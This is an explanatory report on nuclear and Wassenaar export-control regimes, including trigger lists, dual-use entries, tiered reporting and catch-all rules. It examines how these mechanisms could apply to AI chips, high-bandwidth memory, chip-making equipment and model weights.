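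Meanwhile, the Trump administration had negotiated with Gulf states one by one. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. The companies had to meet security and reporting requirements, which the department did not specify in its announcement. The new rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to the Emirates unless the deal involves only certain preapproved entities. Any government can find out how to qualify under the NSG's published conditions, whereas a country that wants the same treatment as the Emirates has to negotiate.

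The new rule also sets conditions on how data centres use their chips. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP to a company headquartered in China or another restricted country. Data centres that share workloads count together towards this threshold, which equals about 760 H100s. Running for 90 days at 40 per cent utilisation, those chips would perform about 2.3 × 10^24 operations, roughly a fortieth of a 10^26 FLOP training run.

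A data centre that later rents that much computing power to such a company needs American permission, even though the chips are already installed. The supplier must tell the buyer about this requirement and should keep records of how the data centre checks its customers. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that if a data centre won't provide this information, the supplier is presumed under the rule to have known of the prohibited use.

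The rule resembles the trigger list's entry for graphite, because the same chip needs a licence for one use but not another. Its legal basis is uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the Bureau had advised that providing computing capacity was outside its regulations. The Bureau had also supported a bill that would have given it the power to control remote access.

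### Checking where the chips are

A government has to know where the chips are to enforce any of these conditions. Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore and a major Nvidia customer, faced allegations of helping to provide restricted chips to China, and the Commerce Department blacklisted it in November 2026 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have some mechanism for detecting diversion. A House committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). That version did not require location tracking or remote shut-off. It allowed periodic on-site audits as one mechanism and gave the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With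 the Chip Security Act*, objects that audits should be random or at very short notice, as in nuclear inspections, because a company that knows the date can move things off-site first.

By early December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to include the act in the annual defence bill, as Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress had not yet passed the bill. The act would direct the Commerce Department to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring.

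With the strictest kind of tracking, a chip replies to a signal from a server at a known place. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 km per second. If a chip replies to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, its greatest possible distance d by fibre is

d = 200,000 × 0.010 / 2 = 1,000 km

Mainland China is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore at its closest point, so the chip can't be there. A slow reply is harder to interpret, since a congested network also causes delays. Each chip also needs a secret key that nobody can copy, or another machine could answer in its place.

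The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Representative Bill Foster says Nvidia, a member of the association, told him privately that it could meet the requirements. At the end of November Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds", which specialise in renting out AI chips, to use its tracking software outside the United States. The US government could then audit the chips' locations, so some tracking seems feasible even if the bill fails.

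### No inspectorate for AI

For AI chips, the seller, the data centre and the American government check compliance with these terms, and no international inspectorate is involved. In the nuclear field, the IAEA carries out about 3,000 inspections and similar visits a year, and every supplier can use its findings. Other states that supply chips have less reason to trust the results of the chip checks than those of an international body, and a buyer may suspect American inspectors of looking for things other than chips.

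Knowing where a chip is doesn't show what it is being used for. Nuclear accounting works because plutonium that leaves a plant is missing from its stock. But ten thousand chips could be used for a forbidden three-month training run without leaving the building, and a count would still find them all. To check how the chips are used, inspectors would need records that the operator can't falsify, and probably some access to customers' confidential work.

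Conditions on imported chips have the same weakness that critics saw in India's exemption. A country could assign its imported chips to civilian companies and use domestic ones to train military models. An equivalent of full-scope safeguards would have to cover every large cluster in the country, whoever made the chips, which the US rules don't require.

Chip suppliers also have less influence after a sale than reactor suppliers do. A reactor needs fuel every year or two, so its supplier can punish a violation by withholding fuel. Chips keep working for years without new deliveries, though their owner will eventually want faster ones.

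### An EDP test for racks and weights

Most items that meet the NSG's test have peaceful uses too. An AI version of the test could likewise cover items especially designed for training or running the most capable models. A list limited to AI products made only for dangerous uses would contain very little, perhaps a model trained to break into computer systems, and even that could help a company test its own defences.

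Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 is a rack that connects 72 chips so closely that they can work almost as one. Nvidia markets it for very large models, and its fast links would be wasted on ordinary office computing, so it would probably count as especially designed for such models. An identical rack that answers customers' questions for a bank would probably count too. A 10^26 FLOP training run in 90 days takes about 200 such racks at 40 per cent utilisation, and nothing about one rack shows whether the buyer has 199 more.

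The test would therefore need a quantity limit, as in the heavy water entry, or an end-use condition, as in the graphite entry. Under the AI Diffusion Rule's quantity limit, most buyers could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, which is about ten of these racks.

An EDP test is harder to apply to model weights, because developers train general models for many purposes. But the trigger list defines plutonium by its composition instead of by that test, and an AI list could similarly define weights by training compute or by performance in tests. Safeguards would still be a problem, because a company still has all its weights after someone copies them, whereas stealing 8 kg of plutonium leaves a plant 8 kg short. Returning the weights to the supplier would achieve little, since the buyer might have kept a copy. Published weights would probably be exempt, just as the trigger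 list's controls on technology exempt information in the public domain.

The NSG's terms for enrichment plants suit model weights better, because they let a buyer operate a plant without learning how to build another. A developer could install a model on sealed computers in the buyer's country, where the buyer could use the model but not extract its weights. The buyer's government would have to accept equipment it can't open, and the developer would have to trust the seals while someone else guards the computers.

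## Items with both nuclear and civilian uses

A country that wants to avoid the inspections that come with an imported enrichment plant can try to build its own from ordinary industrial goods. Iraq's attempt to do this in the 1980s led the NSG to add its dual-use list.

### What Iraq bought

A gas centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas at high speed inside a thin-walled tube called a rotor. The trigger list covered centrifuges and the parts especially designed for them, but not the steel and machine tools that a factory could use to make those parts. According to Reitmann's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group*, Iraq diverted dual-use imports to a secret weapons programme. The IAEA was inspecting Iraq's declared nuclear facilities at the time.

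In the late 1980s Iraq bought flow-forming machines from a German company, H&H Metalform. These machines use rollers to press a metal tube against a core until the wall is thin and even. Manufacturers make rocket casings and car wheels this way, but Iraq also used the machines to make rotors for uranium centrifuges. It also bought about 100 tonnes of maraging steel, a very strong alloy that aircraft makers use for landing gear. Iraq was making parts itself that it could have imported only under safeguards.

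The new list had some 65 items and took effect on 1 January 1993, according to VERTIC's *Export control over nuclear and other radioactive material*. The edition in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of Kazakhstan* (2019) covers flow-forming machines that have at least three rollers and can work under computer control. It also covers maraging steel with a strength of at least 1,950 megapascals, except pieces that measure 75 mm or less in every direction. The entry for the cores on which rotors are formed also starts at 75 mm, so the exception probably exempts pieces too small for a rotor.

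### A fixed list and a judgement about risk

The dual-use list is definitive, so an item that does not meet every figure in an entry is not on the list. An exporter can often check this with a data sheet.

Under the Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines, trigger-list items have fixed conditions of supply, but for dual-use items the exporting government estimates the risk of misuse. That government should refuse an export if the item is for a nuclear explosive or an unsafeguarded fuel cycle in a non-nuclear-weapon state, or if the risk of diversion to either is unacceptable. Officials weigh nine factors, including whether the item suits the stated use, whether that use suits the buyer, and whether the buyer has a record of secret procurement.

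The end user should still state what the item is for and where it will be, and the supplier should get an explicit assurance that neither the item nor any copy will serve a forbidden purpose. But the buyer's country doesn't need full-scope safeguards. Under the normal rules, a Pakistani car factory can buy a listed machine tool from an NSG member if officials believe the tool will stay there, even though Pakistan can't buy a new reactor.

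In 2001 Iraq ordered tens of thousands of high-strength aluminium tubes, 81 mm in diameter. The list covers tubes of such alloys if they are wider than 75 mm and have a strength of at least 460 megapascals, as these did. The CIA concluded that Iraq wanted them for centrifuges. Experts at the US Energy Department thought they were for artillery rockets, and investigators after the 2003 invasion agreed. The tubes were correctly subject to licensing, but their specifications weren't enough to establish what Iraq meant to do with them.

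### "Significant" and "controllable"

NSG members word the entries narrowly to cover only items that are "significant" and "controllable", terms the IAEA circular of May 2026 uses but does not define. An item is presumably significant if it could contribute greatly to one of the forbidden activities.

A change to the entry for carbon-fibre and similar tubes shows how members adjust an entry to keep it significant. The Nuclear Suppliers Group explains that it widened the entry because it had raised the maximum diameter of centrifuges on the trigger list from 400 to 650 mm. It also added a maximum wall thickness of 12 mm to limit the entry to thin-walled tubes. The entry therefore no longer covers a pipe 300 mm across with a 20 mm wall, but it now covers a thin-walled tube 500 mm across.

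Whether an item can be controlled seems to depend partly on who else sells it. According to Reitmann, the NSG's technical experts discuss removing items that have become too widely available for a control to work. Evans (2009) writes in *Technological Ambiguity & the Wassenaar Arrangement* that international technology controls assume governments know whom to direct them against, can control transfers, and can define the items. According to the encyclopedia article *Wassenaar Arrangement*, the group's criteria for its own lists similarly include availability outside the group and whether members can write a clear and objective specification.

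Neither test requires civilian use to be rare. The list covers lathes that position a tool to within 6 thousandths of a millimetre, which many ordinary factories need. It leaves out machines that can make only gears, crankshafts, cutting tools or a few other parts. A large civilian market means more licence applications, but members can accept that if the item matters enough.

### Frequency changers, figure by figure

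The outer wall of a centrifuge rotor moves at π × diameter × turns per second. In Iran's first type of centrifuge, the rotor is about 100 mm wide and turns 1,064 times a second, so the wall moves at about 334 metres per second. A simple two-pole motor turns once for each cycle of its electricity supply, so it would need a supply at 1,064 hertz (Hz) to drive this rotor. A frequency changer converts the 50 or 60 Hz mains supply to that frequency.

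The entry in the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *NSG Part 2 Guidelines* (2023) has three figures, and a frequency changer must meet all of them:

- **Multiphase output of at least 40 volt-amperes.** This is less than many light bulbs used to draw. A rotor spins in a vacuum and needs little power once it is up to speed, so a higher limit might miss a unit built for a single centrifuge.
- **A frequency of at least 600 Hz.** At 600 Hz, the wall of a 100 mm rotor would move at only 188 metres per second, so the limit leaves a wide margin for rotors of this size. The margin disappears for wider rotors. A 200 mm rotor with the same kind of motor would reach 334 metres per second at 532 Hz, and the entry would miss its frequency changer.
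- **Frequency control better than 0.2 per cent.** At 1,064 Hz, this is about 2 Hz. Rotors vibrate dangerously at certain speeds, so the operator has to keep them steadily away from those speeds.

These limits leave out most drives for pumps, fans and conveyor belts, which run at much lower frequencies, and the 400 Hz power supplies common on aircraft. They can still cover civilian products such as the drive for a cutting tool that turns at 60,000 revolutions per minute, which needs 1,000 Hz if the motor has two poles. If a frequency changer is part of a machine tool or a vehicle, the entry applies only if the unit would still meet the three figures once removed. Governments also consider whether it is the principal element of the product, judging by quantity, value and know-how. An expensive drilling machine with one small frequency changer would normally be exempt, but a set of thirty frequency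 changers bolted to cheap metal frames should not be.

Some manufacturers use software to limit their drives to just below 600 Hz so that they can sell them without a licence. Because a buyer might unlock the higher frequencies, the list also covers software and encryption keys that raise an unlisted unit to the controlled performance. Governments also consider hardware and software limits when they classify a unit. An AI list could adopt the same rule, so that if a company sold a chip with part of its speed disabled, the code that restored the speed would also need a licence.

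The control list entry for frequency changers has not kept them out of every centrifuge programme. The Stuxnet virus, which damaged Iranian centrifuges around 2010, searched for frequency changers made by two companies, one Finnish and one Iranian, so Iran evidently had a domestic supplier by then.

### After one supplier refuses

In the late 1970s a British company sold Pakistan frequency changers, supposedly for a textile mill. Britain tightened its controls, and by 1980 Pakistani agents were buying the components in Canada. NSG members addressed this problem in 1992 by agreeing to notify each other when they refused a dual-use export. They also agreed to a no-undercut rule, under which a member must consult whichever member refused a sale before approving that sale itself.

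Suppose a company in a non-member state orders 60 frequency changers with an output of 1,200 Hz from a German manufacturer and says they are for its milling machines.

1. German officials discover that the company owns only four milling machines, and they refuse a licence.
2. Germany sends the other members a denial notification with the item and the buyer.
3. The company orders the same goods from a manufacturer in Japan, which applies for a licence.
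4. Japanese officials find the German notification. They can refuse the sale at once, but they must consult Germany before approving it.
5. Germany explains its reasons, as far as it is willing to share them.
6. Japan decides. If the company has meanwhile shown Japanese officials a new factory with 56 more milling machines, they may reasonably approve the sale.

Japan could also approve the sale for worse reasons, because the rule requires only consultation. The company could order through a new firm that isn't named in any notification, or go to a supplier outside the NSG. Even so, an official who would otherwise have seen only a plausible order now knows that another government found something wrong with it.

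Refusals are rare enough for officials to consult each other about each one. Reitmann cites EU figures for 2022, in which export controls covered 2 per cent of all exports and governments refused 0.04 per cent, or about one fiftieth of the controlled trade. But the rule depends on trust, and Reitmann reports that members now share less because relations between several of them have worsened. Members also have not agreed to show their refusals to the IAEA, which wants them as clues to secret programmes. Some governments worry about the commercial information in them.

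For AI, the rule would help most with chip-making equipment, because a buyer refused by the Netherlands could otherwise try Japan or the United States. It would help less with the most advanced AI chips, because American companies design most of them, so the buyer has few other governments to try, and because smugglers can order through new intermediaries.

### Testing the inputs to AI computing

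An AI list would first need a definition of the activities for which an item must be significant to be controlled. The NSG defines the forbidden activities precisely. For example, an unsafeguarded fuel cycle includes running a reactor with no obligation to accept IAEA safeguards. The nearest equivalent in AI might be a training run above 10^26 FLOP that no government has reviewed, but no international agreement forbids such a run.

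If governments did agree on such a definition, they could compare the main inputs as follows.

| Input | Main suppliers | Other uses | Significant | Controllable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory (HBM) | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Scientific computers, some network equipment | Yes | Yes, for now |
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography machines | ASML | Chips for phones and personal computers | Yes | Yes |
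| Older immersion lithography machines | ASML, Nikon | Many kinds of chip | Yes | Partly |
| Advanced packaging | Mainly TSMC; also Intel, Samsung, ASE and Amkor | Server and high-end consumer processors | Yes | Partly |
| Optical links | Many, including large Chinese companies | Telephone networks, ordinary data centres | In large clusters | Hardly |
| Ordinary processors | Intel, AMD and many others | Almost all computing | Slightly | Hardly |
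| Power equipment | Many | Factories, hospitals, towns | Only in bulk | Hardly |

HBM passes both tests most clearly. It consists of stacked memory chips placed beside the processor, which would otherwise be idle much of the time for lack of data. The 32,500 H100s in the earlier 90-day training run contain about 160,000 stacks. One stack is as insignificant as one frequency changer, since a country would need several thousand of Iran's early centrifuges to make material for one bomb a year. The NSG sets no minimum quantity for frequency changers and leaves officials to judge the size of the order.

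A single threshold also separates high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from comparable civilian memory. Since December 2024 the United States has controlled memory that transfers more than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre of package. An HBM3 stack transfers 819 gigabytes per second on about 110 square millimetres, or 7.4 per square millimetre. The fast memory in a new gaming graphics card transfers about 128 gigabytes per second on 168 square millimetres, or 0.8 per square millimetre. Two of the three main suppliers are South Korean, so the control depends heavily on South Korea's cooperation or on American claims over goods made with US technology. It will weaken if the Chinese memory maker CXMT can produce HBM in quantity.

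Controls on HBM also need something like the NSG's rule on principal elements. The research firm SemiAnalysis reported in 2025 that Chinese buyers were importing HBM attached to cheap processors with solder that melted easily, so they could remove and reuse the memory. Under the NSG's approach, officials would treat such a product as memory, because the processor adds little to its value.

Lithography machines have far more civilian uses, but they are large and expensive, there are few of them, and they need regular service from the manufacturer. The older immersion machines are harder to control than extreme ultraviolet ones because chip makers in China already own many of them. A list should at least cover used machines on the same terms as new ones, as the NSG list does.

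Advanced packaging, which joins processors and HBM into one unit, is a service as much as a product. A designer can send chips to a packaging plant abroad and get them back finished. A control list would therefore have to cover either the service or the equipment, and makers of other chips use much of the same equipment. Under a US rule of January 2025, an approved packaging company could certify that a chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors, which helped to show that it was not a restricted AI chip.

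The remaining inputs are poor candidates for control, mainly because no numerical threshold separates the ones used for large AI systems from the rest. Optical links carry data between racks, and a large cluster needs very many of them, but telephone companies and ordinary data centres buy similar ones. Some of the largest makers are Chinese, so a group of suppliers without China would control little of the market. An AI server needs only a few ordinary processors, and its builder can choose among several brands. A power transformer that can supply the 23 megawatts for those 32,500 H100s could equally supply a factory. Large orders for power equipment may still be a sign that someone is building a big data centre, but a government can notice them without requiring a licence.

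## Wassenaar's basic, sensitive and very sensitive lists

The tiers of Wassenaar's Dual-Use List mainly help governments notice one another's sales. Members have agreed to control every item on the list, whatever its tier, but they share more information, and share it sooner, about items in higher tiers.

The Sensitive List and the Very Sensitive List are annexes that repeat some entries from the Dual-Use List, often with stricter figures. Everything on the Very Sensitive List is also on the Sensitive List. In the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Initial Elements* (1996), the group's founding document, members called the three lists tier 1, tier 2 and a "sub-set" of tier 2. They adopted the present names in 2003.

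### What members report

The table shows members' duties under the 2014 text of the Initial Elements, which the Wassenaar Arrangement includes in its basic documents.

| Duty | Basic List | Sensitive List | Very Sensitive List |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control exports | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Report refusals | Totals, twice a year | Each one, preferably within 30 days and at most 60 | Same as Sensitive List |
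| Report approvals or transfers | No | Totals, twice a year | Same as Sensitive List |
| Report approving a sale that another member refused in the past three years | No | Each one, preferably within 30 days and at most 60 | Same as Sensitive List |
| Exert "extreme vigilance" | No | No | Yes |

These reports cover only sales to countries outside the group, so Germany doesn't report a sale of sensitive items to Japan. A government reports a refusal only if it judges that its reasons were relevant to the group's purposes.

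The reports differ in detail as well as in timing. For refusals on the Basic List, members give the destination country, the item, the number of licences and units, and the reason. For refusals on the two annexes, they also name the buyer, any agents and the final user, with addresses and the stated use. For approvals, they report only the item, the number of units and the destination country. Other members therefore learn which buyers were refused a sensitive item, but not which were approved. They can request more information through diplomatic channels.

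Russia and Ukraine have a reservation about the duty to control every item on the Dual-Use List, which they regard as a reference list that helps them select goods to control. France shared this position until 2009, when members removed its name, at its request, from the footnote recording the position.

### Approving what another member refused

Suppose that on 1 March 2027 Canada refuses to sell ten sonar systems from the Sensitive List to a company outside the group. On 1 February 2029 Italy approves an essentially identical sale. Less than three years have passed, so Italy must tell all the other members by 2 April. If it had approved the sale in April 2030, it would not have had to notify them.

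The duty doesn't restrict Italy's decision, because it applies only after Italy has made it. The NSG's no-undercut rule would have required Italy to consult Canada first. Under Wassenaar's rule, Italy doesn't have to ask for Canada's reasons, explain its own or delay the shipment, and the sonars may arrive before the notice does. The Initial Elements also don't define "essentially identical", so if the company ordered a slightly different model, Italy could treat the order as a new transaction.

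The rule can still influence a decision, since Italian officials know that Canada will find out and may complain. The rule would be hard to extend to the Basic List because reports of refusals there don't name the buyer, so Italian officials often couldn't tell that Canada had refused the same company.

### The criteria for each tier

The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Compendium of Best Practice Documents* (2018) contains the criteria for all three lists. An item belongs on the Dual-Use List if it is a "major or key" element in making, using or improving military capabilities. Members also consider:

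- whether countries outside the group sell it
- whether governments can control its export effectively
- whether they can specify it clearly and objectively
- whether another regime already controls it

An item on the Sensitive List must be a key element "directly related" to advanced conventional military capabilities, and its spread must significantly undermine the group's aims. An item on the Very Sensitive List must be "essential" for the most advanced of these capabilities. Members have no formula for telling "directly related" from "essential", and they work out the performance figures case by case.

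Under a note to the criteria, members should not put "general commercially applied materials or components" on the Sensitive List. AI chips arguably fit this description, since banks, film studios and drug companies all use them. Members can make an exception in special circumstances if they think an item warrants transparency. Otherwise AI chips would probably stay on the Basic List, and members would not report approved sales.

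Members can also put the knowledge of how to make something in a higher tier than the thing itself. The Sensitive List in the Wassenaar Arrangement's *List of Dual Use Goods and Technologies Munitions List* (2022) has had no entries for machine tools since 2002, but it still covers software and technology for developing or producing some of the most accurate ones. An AI list could similarly treat the designs for an advanced chip as sensitive and leave the chip on the Basic List.

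The only computers on the Sensitive List are radiation-hardened ones, and the Very Sensitive List has no electronics or computers, so neither annex covers computers for their speed.

### Sonar on all three lists

An active sonar sends out pulses of sound and picks up the echoes. Navies use low frequencies to find distant submarines because seawater absorbs them less. It absorbs about 1.2 decibels (dB) per kilometre at 10 kilohertz (kHz), but only about 0.07 dB at 1 kHz. Over the 40 km round trip to a submarine 20 km away, absorption reduces a 10 kHz pulse to less than a fifty-thousandth of its original intensity, but a 1 kHz pulse only to about half. Both pulses also weaken as they spread out.

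The entry for sonars that detect or locate objects therefore has lower frequency limits in the higher tiers:

| List | Frequency | Sound level at 1 metre |
|---|---|---|
| Dual-Use List | Below 10 kHz | Any |
| Sensitive List | Below 5 kHz | Any |
| Sensitive List | 5 to 10 kHz | Above 224 dB |
| Very Sensitive List | 30 hertz to 2 kHz | Above 210 dB |

The Dual-Use List and the Sensitive List share several other criteria, such as a beam narrower than 1 degree at frequencies below 100 kHz or a display range of more than 5,120 metres. A sonar that meets any of these is on both lists even if its frequency is above 10 kHz.

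A sonar that meets none of the other criteria is on the Basic List if it transmits at 8 kHz and 200 dB, and on the Sensitive List if it transmits at 4 kHz and the same level. At 1.5 kHz, it is on the Sensitive List at 205 dB and on the Very Sensitive List at 215 dB. The Very Sensitive List's sound threshold is lower than the Sensitive List's 224 dB because a low-frequency pulse doesn't have to be as loud to travel far.

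These figures come from the December 2022 edition. The American copy of the Sensitive List, in CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 6 to Part 774*, had the same sonar limits in August 2026.

Members separate the tiers differently for other items. The Dual-Use List covers equipment that processes signals from towed underwater microphones if its user can reprogram it, but the annexes cover it only if it also processes the signals in real time. Materials specially designed to absorb radar and other electromagnetic waves are under the same entry in the Dual-Use List and both annexes, so none of them is on the Basic List.

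### What national law adds

Under the Initial Elements, members exert extreme vigilance by applying their own "national conditions and criteria". The Wassenaar Arrangement's compendium includes some practices they agreed on in 2000 for the Very Sensitive List. Under these practices, officials decide on each application individually and consult other agencies about whether the quantity and technical level suit the stated use. They may visit the buyer beforehand, and ask for a promise not to re-export the item and for proof of delivery from the receiving government.

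The compendium allows less paperwork for the two lower tiers. A government can give one exporter a global licence to ship unlimited quantities to certain countries or buyers. It can also issue a general licence that any qualifying exporter can use, or exempt some exports from licensing. None of these practices is binding, and not every member follows them all.

US export rules treat the two tiers differently. According to *The Wassenaar Arrangement List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies*, an American guide from 2008 or earlier, companies can export some Sensitive List items under licence exceptions, without applying for a licence. They must report shipments of these items to countries outside the group, which gives the US government the figures for its own reports. Items on the Very Sensitive List generally don't qualify for licence exceptions, so exporters must apply whenever the destination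 requires a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security includes that list in its regulations, with the same 210 dB limit for sonar.

An American manufacturer exporting the 1.5 kHz sonar to a country for which such sonars need a licence therefore generally has to apply for one if the sonar produces 215 dB. A 205 dB version may qualify for an exception.

Other governments include the tiers in their rules. The UK Government's *UK Export Control List 2025* (2025) marks individual entries as sensitive or very sensitive, and the Australian Government's *Defence and Strategic Goods List 2021* (2021) reproduces both annexes. The EU is stricter about some of the same items. Most dual-use goods move freely between member states, but a company needs a licence to send radar-absorbing material from one to another.

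### Arguments about graded reporting

Graded reporting takes little extra work because a licensing office already has most of the information. It has to write individual notices only when it refuses a sale of items on the annexes or approves a sale that another member refused. For the Basic List, it reports its total refusals twice a year.

It can also give early warning. If a company fails to buy a sensitive item in one country, every other member should know the names of the company and its agents within two months. The totals for approved sales help members spot the destabilising accumulations that Wassenaar aims to prevent, which no government can recognise from its own sales alone. Five members might each approve a modest sale to the same country without realising how much it was buying in total.

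Rivals can accept exchanging reports more easily than a veto. Under COCOM, one member could block another's exports to the Eastern bloc. In 1996, Russia and the United States would hardly have given each other a veto over their sales, but both were willing to exchange reports. Russia, Ukraine and the United States are all still members of Wassenaar.

The main objection is that a government can fulfil every reporting duty and still sell whatever it likes. Each government even decides for itself what "extreme vigilance" means, and faces no penalty for careless sales or missing reports.

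Members treat the reports as privileged diplomatic communications, so legislators and researchers can't check whether they are complete. Notices of refused sales also go to every member, including Russia, so a government that refused a sale because of secret intelligence has a reason to leave out details. The Initial Elements describe the required contents only as "indicative".

The little public evidence available supports the critics. In 2002 the GAO concluded that members of the multilateral regimes, including Wassenaar, needed to report licensing decisions more fully and quickly to monitor purchases by countries of concern. Outsiders have no good way to find out whether reporting has improved since then. Supporters can fairly answer that members would not have agreed to anything stricter, but this doesn't show that the reports have stopped a dangerous sale.

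### Three chip sales

An AI version could borrow its thresholds from existing rules. The Basic List could cover data-centre chips in the EU's lower band, with a TPP from 1,600 up to 6,000 and a high enough performance density. The Sensitive List could start at a TPP of 6,000 and the Very Sensitive List at 21,000, where American case-by-case review for China ends.

A data-centre company in a country outside the group places three orders. The first is for 20,000 chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800, the second is for 8,000 chips as fast as Nvidia's H200, and the third is for 9,000 chips as fast as Nvidia's B200. One member refuses the second order, so the company takes it to another member.

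| Chips | Tier | Decision | What the other members learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 at 4,800 TPP | Basic | Member A approves in January | Nothing |
| 8,000 like the H200 | Sensitive | Member B refuses on 3 March | By 2 May: the buyer, its agents, the stated use and the reason for refusal |
| The same 8,000 | Sensitive | Member C approves on 1 June | By 31 July: that C approved the sale. Also 8,000 units in C's half-year total for that country |
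| 9,000 like the B200 | Very Sensitive | Member D approves on 15 June | 9,000 units in D's half-year total for that country |

Any member can add the half-year totals and find that 17,000 advanced chips went to one country. Running for 90 days at 40 per cent utilisation, those chips could perform about 8.8 × 10^25 operations. Members also know that one company bought 8,000 of them after a refusal.

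They can't see the 20,000 slower chips, or that the same company bought all the chips. Together, the 37,000 chips could perform about 1.06 × 10^26 operations in 90 days, just over the 10^26 threshold used in the earlier examples, though a run on three kinds of chip would probably be less efficient. An alert official could ask D who bought the 9,000 chips, but D doesn't have to answer.

The best chance to spot the pattern comes before D approves the last order. By then D has B's notice, which names the company. If D's officials look the company up, they can ask B about the refusal and C about its approval. But they will find nothing if the company has ordered through a new subsidiary.

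Members could easily improve the reports by giving totals in TPP as well as in units. In this example, the Sensitive List covers chips from 6,000 to just under 21,000 TPP, so 8,000 units could mean very different amounts of computing power. Members could also report large approvals on the Basic List, which would have revealed the first order. Naming the buyers of approved chips would help most, but governments might object that this would reveal their companies' customers to competitors.

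The group's membership is a harder problem. Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the advanced AI chips, is not a member, and neither are Singapore, Malaysia or the United Arab Emirates. If a Malaysian company resold chips to a third country, a member would have to report the sale only if it needed that member's permission. Sales to data centres inside member countries would also go unreported, even if foreign customers rented the chips.

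American companies design most of these chips, so the US government may already know more about the sales than it could learn from other members' reports. It would mostly give information to other members, including Russia, and would want something in return, such as reports from the Netherlands and Japan on chip-making equipment. Those reports could work better than reports on chips, since there are fewer machines and the manufacturers know where most of them are.

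For model weights, the number of units would mean very little, since the buyer can copy them. A refusal would still be worth reporting, because other governments would learn who was trying to get the weights and through which intermediaries.

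## Controls on unlisted items by end use and end user

The tiers described so far cover only listed items. Exact parameters help an honest exporter see which products need a licence, but they also help a buyer see which products don't. In about 2002 the German company Optronic received an order for aluminium tubes, supposedly for a Chinese aircraft manufacturer. The tubes were reportedly made of a common alloy with a strength of about 310 megapascals, well below the 460 megapascals at which the NSG's dual-use controls on such tubes begin.

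German officials suspected that North Korea would use the tubes as outer casings for uranium centrifuges. A casing doesn't spin, so it can be weaker than a rotor. The officials told the company it needed a licence, but in April 2003 its owner shipped 22 tonnes of the tubes anyway. The cargo reached Egypt before the authorities had it unloaded, and a German court later sent the owner to prison.

Germany could act because it had a catch-all control, which lets a government require a licence for an unlisted item based on its suspected end use or end user. All three regimes now have a version of this control.

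### How the regimes' versions differ

Under the MTCR Guidelines, an exporter needs a licence for an unlisted item if the authorities have informed it that the item may be intended for a missile or drone that delivers weapons of mass destruction. If the exporter is aware of such a purpose but hasn't heard from the authorities, it must notify them, and they decide whether it needs a licence.

The government can therefore act on a possibility, but the Guidelines impose a duty on exporters only when they have knowledge. EU law allows member states to impose a duty on suspicion alone. Even the duty to notify under the Guidelines applies only "to the extent compatible with national export controls".

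NSG members adopted their mechanism at a meeting in Göteborg in 2004. According to the IAEA circular of May 2026, the mechanism gives governments a legal basis for controlling unlisted nuclear-related items that are or may be intended for use in connection with a nuclear weapons programme.

Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed on a narrower rule in 2003, probably because an army can use almost any industrial product. The rule applies only to destinations under a binding UN arms embargo, or under a regional embargo that the exporting state is bound by or has chosen to follow.

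| Regime | Suspected use | Destinations | If the exporter knows of the use |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTCR | Delivery systems for weapons of mass destruction, except manned aircraft | All | It notifies the authorities, if national law allows |
| NSG | Nuclear weapons programme | All | National law decides |
| Wassenaar | Military end use | Under a UN or relevant regional arms embargo | It notifies the authorities |

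The Wassenaar version would do little to control AI chips. China is under no UN arms embargo, so a member that follows no regional embargo against China does not have to apply the rule there. Each government may write its own definition of military end use, but the suggested one is narrow, because the item has to be used together with something on the exporting country's military list. That would cover a processor inside an armed drone, but probably not the same processor in a data centre that translates intercepted messages.

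Members may adopt stricter national rules and have agreed to share information about refusals under this rule. But if German officials warn a German exporter about an order, a Japanese exporter can still fill it until Japanese officials warn that exporter too.

### One shipment under an end-use rule, a list and a letter

People often use "catch-all" for three separate kinds of export control. An end-use rule requires a licence to export to any buyer for a particular purpose. An end-user list restricts exports to named buyers, whatever the purpose. A government can also notify one company in writing that a particular product or customer now requires a licence.

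Suppose a research institute in China orders 6,000 processors from an American manufacturer. Each performs 90 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 1,440. That is below 1,600, the lowest American and European threshold for AI chips.

The manufacturer may still need a licence under the American end-use rule for supercomputers. The rule defines a supercomputer as a system that can perform 100 quadrillion 64-bit or 200 quadrillion 32-bit operations per second within about 1,180 cubic metres. If each processor performs 40 trillion 32-bit operations per second, 6,000 of them perform 240 quadrillion. The manufacturer needs a licence if it knows that the institute will install all of them in one hall of 1,000 cubic metres. It wouldn't need one under this rule if the institute were putting them in desktop computers across sixty offices.

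The desktop computers would make no difference if the institute were on the Entity List, the US government's main list of restricted foreign buyers. For most buyers on the list, an exporter needs a licence for anything that US export rules cover, even ten processors. But if an unlisted, legally separate subsidiary placed the order, the manufacturer could ship without a licence.

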